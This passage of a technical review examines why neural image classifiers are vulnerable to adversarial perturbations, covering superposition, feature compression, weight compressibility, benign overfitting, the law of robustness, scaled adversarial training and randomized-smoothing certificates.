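The bias b can be negative, which removes small false readings. When features are common, the trained model stores only about as many as it has dimensions. As features become rarer, it stores more of them, and they overlap. Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability by finding the most damaging input change for each output and taking the worst case. Vulnerability rose with superposition. When Gorton and Lewis repeated this with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of stored features per dimension was about 0.99.

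Gorton and Lewis then used an ordinary gradient attack to maximize the reconstruction error, limiting the perturbation to 10% of the average input length. They trained 30 models, varying the share of inputs that contained a given feature from 100% down to 10%. Models with more superposition were again more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the model stored its features in opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and a ReLU removes the interference when only one of them is present. This may explain the dip, but Gorton and Lewis leave the cause as an open question.

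This experiment changes the inputs as well as the model, because making the features sparser also makes the test data sparser. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a model look more stable, so the true effect would be stronger than the measured one.

The reverse intervention was to train new models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In a comparison of two models, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one. Many of the adversarially trained models were more stable than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their total.

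The toy model almost guarantees some result of this kind. Its only parameters are W and b, so training can reduce its sensitivity only by changing the feature directions, their lengths, or the bias. A deep network has many other ways to become more stable, such as ignoring certain patterns in the pixels.

### An indirect test on ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis looked for the same relationship in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others adversarially with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units chosen from a large set, where each unit stands for one estimated feature. If a layer has more superposition, a sparse autoencoder should rebuild its activations less accurately.

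For a given number of active units, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more stable networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too, and say they know of no other change that would lower the error. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary in fewer directions. A layer whose activations vary in only eight directions is easy to rebuild from eight units, whether or not its features overlap.

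Gorton and Lewis also counted active units. In the last of the ordinary network's four stages, repeated gradient steps raised the average number of active units per image from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that an attack activates many interfering features. But the fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may activate more units for any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot tell from this experiment how much of the network's instability superposition causes.

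### A task with known features

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate both the correct class and the best attack. The input is divided into k blocks, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, fewer than k, and then computes k class scores. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one, so every success is a real error.

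Let W_e be the matrix that compresses the input x, and let w_c be the list of weights for the score of class c. A change δ raises the score of class t relative to that of class s by

(w_t − w_s)·W_e δ.

The most effective attack δ of a given ℓ2 length is proportional to the gradient, which here is W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The trained networks compress the inputs of each class c along nearly the same direction as that class's readout weights w_c. The attack therefore changes an input of class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). If all the class directions were perpendicular, only the inputs for s and t would change. When the directions overlap, the attack also changes the inputs of other classes.

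Gradient search found attacks whose average cosine similarity with this prediction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of zero. The match shows that the search finds nearly the best change. It is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form, whether or not the classes overlap.

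The experiments that remove the overlap are more informative. When the trained networks had as many dimensions as classes, they used perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. The table gives results for an attack size of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions |
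|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Each column mixes two effects, because adding classes also shrinks the gap between the largest sum and the next. Comparing the two columns separates these effects. The number of classes alone cannot explain why eight classes in 2 dimensions gave a robust accuracy of 11.1% while ten classes in 5 dimensions gave 87.2%.

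### Why attacks might transfer

Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so the best attacks stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks would transfer between networks with the same pattern of overlaps. To vary the pattern, they changed which inputs tended to occur together. In each condition, they trained ten networks from different random starts and compared all 45 pairs.

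| Which classes occur together | Similarity of overlaps between networks (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a circular order | 0.92 | 98% |

When inputs are independent, each network arranges its classes differently, and an attack on one network rarely works on another. Strong correlations leave only one good arrangement, so the networks share it and attacks transfer between them. This explanation is more specific than saying that networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same data, but it is compatible with that view because the data determine the arrangement.

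### The last layer of image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by inserting a narrow layer of m numbers just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They attacked each network with changes of up to 2/255 per coordinate. An attack that made one network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

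They compared this side effect with a prediction from the last layer alone. For each category c other than the original s and the target t, the prediction is w_c·(w_t − w_s). The measured effect is how much the attack changes the score of c, calculated from the gradient at the original image. The table gives the correlation between the two for CIFAR-10, along with the networks' accuracy and the average absolute cosine between category directions.

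| Width of the last layer, m | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, as predicted, and the same trend appears with CIFAR-100, two other image collections and two other network designs. Part of the trend comes from having so few dimensions. If ten categories are spread evenly around a circle and an attack moves the activations in a direction that is random except that it favours the target category over the original, the correlation already averages between 0.6 and 0.7. The measured value of 0.89 is clearly higher, but comparing it with 0.16 overstates the effect of interference.

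Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cut the average overlap to a fifth but raised the accuracy under attack (last column) by only about two percentage points. Overlap in the last layer influences which scores an attack disturbs, but removing most of it hardly makes these networks more stable. Overlapping features in earlier layers could still be responsible for the instability, as could any of the causes that do not involve superposition.

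Stevinson and colleagues take the flat column as evidence that vulnerability is not just due to a shortage of capacity, since narrowing the layer did reduce accuracy on blurred or noisy images. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Earlier work supports this caution, since Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier of 3s and 7s that had no narrow layer in which categories could overlap.

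In a further experiment without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities of this kind. But the correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how large they must be to succeed.

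### Classifiers that read only a few directions

In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier that discards part of the information in its input. It first multiplies its d inputs by a random M×d matrix A, with M much smaller than d, and bases its decision only on the M results.

To make an input x look like an example c of another class, an attacker does not have to turn x into c. A change w is enough if A(x + w) = Ac. The shortest such w is the part of c − x that lies in the M directions A can detect. A random set of M directions out of d captures a share of about M/d of a vector's squared length, so

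length of w ≈ √(M/d) × distance from x to c.

For M = 10 and d = 784, the change is 11% as long as the full difference. The required change is even shorter because the classifier accepts inputs within some distance r of c. The same matrix shrinks random noise by the same factor, so the noise has to be about nine times as long as the chosen change to move the M results equally far. For M = 1, it has to be about √d times as long.

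Xie and colleagues point out that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixels to 10 scores. However, training does not choose the input directions a classifier reads at random. If two classes differ only along one direction, a classifier that reads just that direction keeps all the distance between them. Xie and colleagues concede that linear compression may not be a reasonable model of practical systems, and use it as a first step towards nonlinear compression.

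*Trust but Verify* (2019), a longer paper from the group, describes fragility as an immediate and necessary consequence of compression. That is too strong if compression only means having few intermediate numbers, because even a perfectly stable classifier reduces its input to a single number, the category. Stability depends on which differences between inputs the compression discards, not on how few numbers remain.

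Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, state the hypothesis in a form that allows for this. They suggest that a network keeps a minimal set of features sufficient to classify ordinary inputs and ignores others that carry the same information. This helps it to generalise, but an attacker then has to alter only the features it kept. The redundant features would still indicate the original class, so a classifier that also checked them could detect the change. Xie and colleagues propose a defence on this basis. A generative model produces the closest example to the input that it can from the predicted category, and the system rejects the prediction if the two are too far apart.

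Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use matrix theory to compare networks with optimal classifiers in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*. They prove that a network's stability can degrade as the input dimension d grows. In a shorter presentation of the work, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and Mudumbai report that the smallest change that fools a network can be only 1/√d as long as the smallest change that fools the best possible classifier.

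A simple linear example produces the same factor. Suppose 784 random points in 784 dimensions have independent standard normal coordinates, and each point is its own class. A linear network is trained to output 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. The weights for a point must be at right angles to the other 783 points, which leaves a single direction and ignores nearly everything else that distinguishes the point from the rest. The point's component in that direction is one normally distributed number, usually smaller than 1, and a change of that length along it reduces the score from 1 to 0. A classifier that picks the nearest point would still be correct after any change shorter than half the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is about 18.

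With 392 points instead of 784, hundreds of directions are left over, and the linear network with the smallest weights tolerates changes of about 13. The factor of 1/√d in this example thus depends on having about as many classes as dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and about 150,000 coordinates per image, so the example does not apply to it directly.

In a statement from the University of Iowa (2026), Lu says that fragility is a mathematical consequence of a network using a small subset of meaningful features, and not only a result of non-robust features in the training data. The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with mislabelled images does not conflict with this, because a network that uses only a few of the available patterns may well have learned predictive but fragile ones.

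### Weights concentrated in a few directions

Engineers often want networks they can compress after training by removing neurons or replacing large matrices with smaller ones. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that the properties that make a network compressible also make it easier to fool.

A weight matrix stretches inputs by different factors in different directions. The squares of these factors, called singular values, add up to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a 100×100 matrix has 100 singular values of 1. If four equal singular values made up the same sum of squares and the rest were zero, each of the four would be 5. A much smaller matrix could then replace the original exactly, but a change in one of those four directions would grow fivefold instead of keeping its length. Concentrating the weights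 in a few neurons has a similar effect on changes measured by their largest coordinate.

Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest singular value of an h×h matrix whose k largest singular values dominate. If those k values are equal and the rest are zero, the bound is √h/k times the square root of the sum of squared weights. In the example above, the bound is 25, while the true value is 5. Such a bound is consistent with instability but doesn't prove it, so Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds and rely on experiments.

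Barsbey and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a single hidden layer of 400 neurons and penalised the sum of the singular values while holding the sum of squared weights fixed. As the penalty grew, the networks became easier to compress and their accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden activations by a larger fraction of their length. They found the same relationship between compressibility and vulnerability in convolutional networks and vision transformers. The relationship persisted under adversarial training, although this made all the networks more stable. It also persisted when they trained a compressible network on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained only a new output layer for CIFAR-10.

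The fixed total matters for these results because the group lasso, a common penalty for making networks compressible, also shrinks the weights, which reduces instability. Barsbey and colleagues report that the destabilizing effect of compressibility eventually outweighs the benefit of smaller weights. They also cite earlier studies in which sparse weights improved stability, and others in which moderate sparsity improved it and extreme sparsity harmed it.

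### Telling the explanations apart

For evenly spread features in a linear layer, all three arguments give the same answer, so experiments on such a layer cannot show which of them is the useful description. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the overlaps allow a chosen change to move a reading by 2.24 times the change's length. The matrix W has 20 singular values of 2.24, while 100 perpendicular features would give 100 singular values of 1, with the same sum of squares. The layer detects only 20 of 100 directions, so imitating another random input takes only √(20/100) = 1/2.24, or 45%, of the full difference between the two inputs.

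The explanations differ when features are spread unevenly. Stevinson and colleagues describe two models that each store three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions in both models. Class 3 points halfway between them in the first model, and halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2 in the second. Both models have singular values of √2 and 1, so a measure based on singular values can't distinguish them. But the best input change for raising class 2 over class 1 doesn't change the inputs of class 3 in the first model, and lowers them strongly in the second. A change of the same length also closes √2 times as much of the gap between classes 1 and 2 in the second model. A decisive experiment would vary the overlaps between features in trained image classifiers, keep the singular values, width and accuracy the same, and measure the smallest successful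 attack.

Universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images, offer a way to test whether instability comes from interference or from a few directions that dominate the whole network. If a few directions dominate, one change can exploit them on every image. If interference is the cause, the change that works should depend on the pair of classes involved. Barsbey and colleagues compared networks with increasingly concentrated weights to networks with increasingly large weights. Both became easier to fool one image at a time, but only the concentrated ones became more vulnerable to universal perturbations. This supports the dominant-direction explanation in the networks they trained to be compressible, but it doesn't establish how concentrated the weights of ordinary networks are.

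Measuring how well attacks transfer between networks could test the role of interference. Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other photographs and reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network's category directions were evenly spaced, but their order varied between training runs. If attacks transfer because networks share the same overlaps between features, they should transfer less well between these pretrained networks than between networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

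The pixel-copying experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues limits what superposition can explain. Vulnerability grew with √d even though copied pixels give a network no new properties to store, so the number of features per dimension gives no reason to expect that growth. The compression argument does predict it if the directions the network reads are close to random, because the ℓ2 length of the attack then stays the same while the number of pixels rises. But the calculation for random starting weights predicts the same growth without involving compression, so this result doesn't specifically support the Iowa group's explanation either.

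## Can more parameters or different training restore stability?

Some of the proposed causes of instability suggest remedies. If a network has too little room for its features, more parameters should help. If ordinary training never penalises sensitivity to small changes, adding such a penalty should help too. Both remedies work to some extent, but accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how well, because a large model can predict accurately and still be very unstable.

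### Double descent

Two findings about large models contradict the expectation from classical statistics that a model with more parameters than training examples will fit the noise in its data and then predict badly. In double descent, the error on new inputs rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the weights adequately explains these findings, according to *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026).

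Linear regression shows how double descent arises. Suppose there are N = 1,000 training examples, each with p independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². If p is greater than N, many sets of weights fit every label exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise in the training labels then adds an average squared error on new inputs of

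σ²·p/(N − p − 1) if p < N − 1, and σ²·N/(p − N − 1) if p > N + 1.

| Parameters, p | Error due to noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples N, some combinations of features hardly vary across the examples, and fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. When p is much larger than N, so many solutions fit the training data exactly that the smallest one has modest weights.

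Yet this model with p = 10,000 would predict badly anyway, because a thousand examples determine only a thousand of the 10,000 directions. The fitted weights therefore miss about 90% of the squared length of the true ones. Benign overfitting requires a few strong features that carry the signal and very many weak ones that can absorb the noise.

### Noise hidden in weak directions

Suppose the label is x₁, which has a standard deviation of 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each input also has a million weak coordinates that are unrelated to the label, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. Together they form a vector z of length about 1.

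With 10,000 training examples, the smallest weights that fit every label give x₁ a weight of almost 1 and use the weak coordinates to fit the noise. For each example i, the weights on the weak coordinates include a term eᵢzᵢ, the example's noise times its weak vector. This term reproduces the noise on example i because zᵢ·zᵢ is about 1. For a new input with weak vector z, each overlap z·zᵢ is only about 0.001 in size, because random directions in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The 10,000 terms mostly cancel and add an error of about 0.05 to the prediction, a tenth of the noise in the label.

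An attacker can make all these pieces add up. The slope of the prediction in the weak coordinates is the length of the sum of all the vectors eᵢzᵢ, which is √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50. A change of length 0.02 in the direction of this sum moves the prediction by 1 and would move the true function by at most 0.02. A random change of the same length would move the prediction by about 0.001.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this happens generally in linear regression when overfitting is benign. As N grows, the ordinary error of the smallest exact solution goes to zero, but its error under attack grows without limit, even though the true function is stable. The theorem requires the noise variance to be much greater than the total variance of the weak coordinates divided by N. In the example, these are 0.25 and 0.0001.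 Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training data. They can't be longer than the true weights, so the model is as stable as the true function.

An accurate model can be unstable only because some coordinates vary much less than others. If every coordinate has variance 1, the ordinary squared error equals the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, so an accurate model cannot have a much steeper slope than the true function. Hao and Zhang describe a 2021 analysis of this case by Donhauser and colleagues, covering both regression and classification, and note that attacks have a mild effect there.

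An obvious remedy is to penalise large weights. In the example, adding 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error reduces the slope in the weak coordinates from 50 to 0.5. The weight of x₁ falls by only 1%, and ordinary predictions improve because the model no longer fits the noise. The penalty works well here because the whole signal is in one strong coordinate. If the true function also depends on many weak coordinates, a penalty strong enough to remove the noise also removes signal. Hao and Zhang prove that under conditions like these, no single penalty strength makes both errors small.

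Hao and Zhang obtain similar results for a simplified model of wide two-layer networks, in which the weights hardly move during training. However, the way a model fits the noise matters. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, show that linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs can fit noisy labels and still perform nearly as well as possible on both ordinary and moderately attacked inputs. Hao and Zhang add that this result applies when the noise is low.

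### The law of robustness

How large must a model be to fit noisy labels without becoming unstable? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower limit. They consider models with p adjustable parameters and N training examples whose labels lie between −1 and 1, and make three assumptions:

- the output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large;
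- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with a limited slope is nearly constant over almost all inputs, or are a mixture of groups that do;
- the labels contain noise with variance σ² that no function of the input can predict.

Suppose a model fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, with an average squared error of at most σ² − s. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

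(s/σ)·√(Nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Inputs are scaled to have a length of about 1.

MNIST has N = 60,000 training images of dimension d = 784. With p = 1 million parameters, the bound √(Nd/p) is √47, or about 6.9. If we also ignore the factor s/σ, changing an input by a distance of 0.15 can move some output by 1, although two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. Reducing the bound to 1 takes Nd parameters, or 47 million. Fitting N labels generally takes only about N parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes d times as many.

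The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1, and consider one fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L. Since f is nearly constant over most of the space, it cannot be near 1 on a large share of inputs and also near −1 on a large share. One of these shares is at most about e^(−d/L²). Fitting all N labels requires about half of the training inputs to fall in that rare set, which has a probability of about e^(−Nd/L²), ignoring constants. If each of the p parameters can take m distinguishable values, the model can represent at most mᵖ functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about

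e^(p·ln m − Nd/L²),

which is tiny unless L² is at least about Nd/(p·ln m).

Bubeck and Sellke also show that smooth solutions of nearly the minimum size exist. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least a distance of 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump of the right height on each training point and keep the slope bounded. This takes N(d + 1) parameters, d for each position and one for each height. With fewer parameters, we can project the inputs onto p/N dimensions and place the bumps there. For MNIST-sized data and a million parameters, that is about 17 dimensions instead of 784. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of √(Nd/p), so the bumps must be about 6.9 times steeper, as the law requires.

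### Necessary but not sufficient

The law rules out small smooth models, but it does not guarantee that a large model is smooth. The bumps were constructed by hand, and gradient descent may not find anything like them. In Frei and colleagues' theorem about clustered data, for example, a stable network exists but gradient descent does not reach it.

Hao and Zhang's theorem is compatible with the law, although they present it as evidence against the idea that benign overfitting in large models improves stability. A linear model has exactly as many parameters as input coordinates, so with an exact fit the law's formula becomes σ√N. In the example above, that is 0.5 × √10,000 = 50, which matches the slope found there, although the strong coordinate x₁ does not fit the isoperimetry assumption. The model has a hundred times as many parameters as examples, but that is not enough, because the law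 requires Nd, which is ten billion.

The law also excludes models that do not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a larger model, and cite experiments in which early stopping helped. Copying a large network's behaviour into a small one does not avoid that need, unless the large network is exponentially larger.

The predictions depend heavily on the assumed dimension. In a comparison they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke assume that MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments from 2018, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel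 values and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's dimension is only about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, that would require only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. They caution that data confined to a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension, so neither figure is firm.

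The isoperimetry assumption matters just as much. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and obtains a lower bound of order √(N/p), which does not depend on d. The table compares the bounds for N = 60,000, again ignoring constants and the factor for noise.

| Parameters, p | Isoperimetry in 784 dimensions | Isoperimetry in 15 dimensions | No isoperimetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
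| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 10 million | 2.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

For a million parameters, the law is a serious restriction only if the images really spread out in hundreds of dimensions.

Von Berg and colleagues object to using the Lipschitz constant because rescaling a classifier's scores changes the constant without moving the decision boundary. They replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the boundary. They prove that a classifier's class stability is at most of order √(p/(Nd)) if its training error rate is clearly below the lowest true error rate any classifier in its family can achieve. With p = N and d = 784, this is about 0.036 for inputs of length 1. Stability of order 1 again takes about Nd parameters.

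The proof of this version still assumes isoperimetry and applies directly only to finite families of classifiers. A related measure based on score gaps extends the result to infinite families. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, and stability rose along with test accuracy. Measures based on weight size were largely uninformative.

Other experiments on model size have had conflicting results. Bubeck and Sellke cite several in which larger networks were much more robust, but Hao and Zhang cite several in which greater capacity made networks less robust. The result may depend on the training method and the amount of data.

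### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low average loss J on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for

the minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image, y its label and δ any change that alters no coordinate by more than a limit ε. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255.

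For a linear classifier, the worst change, derived earlier, moves every coordinate by ε against its weight. Suppose the average of coordinate i lies η on the correct side of zero. Giving that coordinate a weight of size |wᵢ| raises the average score by η|wᵢ|, but the attack lowers it by ε|wᵢ|. The coordinate is therefore worth using only if η exceeds ε, at least when the coordinates are independent. This explains why Tsipras and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers ignored weakly correlated pixels.

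In a deep network, the inner maximum has no formula, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Move every coordinate by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any coordinate that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times in all, then update the weights using the altered image.

This makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. The search may also miss the worst change, so a network with low training loss may still be unstable. Researchers therefore test networks with stronger attacks, usually AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

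### How far scale can take it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the results of adversarial training depend on size. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which they made with generative models of varying quality. The loss under attack closely followed

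A/p^α + B/N^β + E,

where A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and both B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. With good images, the most efficient way to spend more computation was to increase p and N at about the same rate.

A smaller network trained on more images can be more robust than a larger one. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters by training on more images. Their best network reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unchanged images. Training it took 300 million different artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

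More data can improve stability even though the law of robustness requires more parameters as N grows. The law applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and a network that sees most images only once or twice has little chance to memorise them. New examples also help to average out fragile weights that come from sampling noise, as in the earlier example with 3,072 noisy features.

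The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computation. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a clear picture of something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

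This suggests that a perfect score under the standard limit is the wrong target, but the human estimate comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project. The estimate of the computation needed to reach human performance is even less certain. It is about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate extends the fitted curve to about a billion times the computation of the project's largest run and assumes no improvement in training methods or network design.

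### Current records

Robust accuracy has risen only slightly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary networks. The table shows the leaders on that list, along with Bartoldson and colleagues' network and a vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

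| Images and limit per coordinate | Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images | Best ordinary network, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
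| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, so it probably took a similar amount of compute to train. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and its organisers may not have listed better results. But *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a network learns more when it uses an image generator's internal representations as well as its pictures. This improved both robust and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

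Training strongly affected robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments too. Their small transformer had a robust accuracy of 71.3%. A model about three times as large reached 72.2%, and training the small one three times as long gave 72.5%. Training the larger model for five times the original length gave 74.97%. At their reported speed, that run would take about 43 hours on a Google TPU v4-256 system, assuming the usual 50,000 images per pass. In a separate comparison, a small transformer trained only on real images had a robust accuracy of 56.9%, and one trained on nine artificial images for every real one had 73.8%.

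Adversarial training also usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found that the adversarially trained networks scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Part of the gap may come from differences in training data and methods. One ImageNet network slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart.

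### From tests to guarantees

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate proves that no change within a given distance alters the answer. One way to obtain certificates is to design the network with a limited Lipschitz constant, so that the gap between its two highest scores determines a guaranteed distance for each input. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that artificial images help these networks too, in some cases raising the share of test images with a certified correct answer by 8 percentage points. It also cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5 points.

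Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any classifier. As *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains, the method adds random noise to the input many times and returns the category that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the classifier chooses category A with probability p_A, which is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

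R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, consider the set of inputs that the original classifier labels A. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so a smaller share of the copies may land in that set. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the worst case. Among all sets that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most lies on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, such a set still contains a share

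Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the copies, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary, but here it is a guarantee and holds for a boundary of any shape. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still have errors very close to the input, but they affect too few noisy copies to change the majority.

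In practice, we have to estimate p_A from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a much larger radius therefore requires stronger noise, which makes images harder to classify.

### The cost of dimension

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 in any number of dimensions. But a change of ε in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so the certificate covers such changes only up to ε = 1.16/√d.

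| d | Certified change per coordinate at σ = 0.5 | σ needed to certify 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 10.6/255 | 0.38 |
| 3,072 | 5.4/255 | 0.75 |
| 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 5.2 |

For a large photograph, the certificate does not cover a change of even one brightness step in every coordinate. Certifying changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate would require noise with a standard deviation five times the full brightness range, and the classifier would still have to be right on 99% of the noisy copies.

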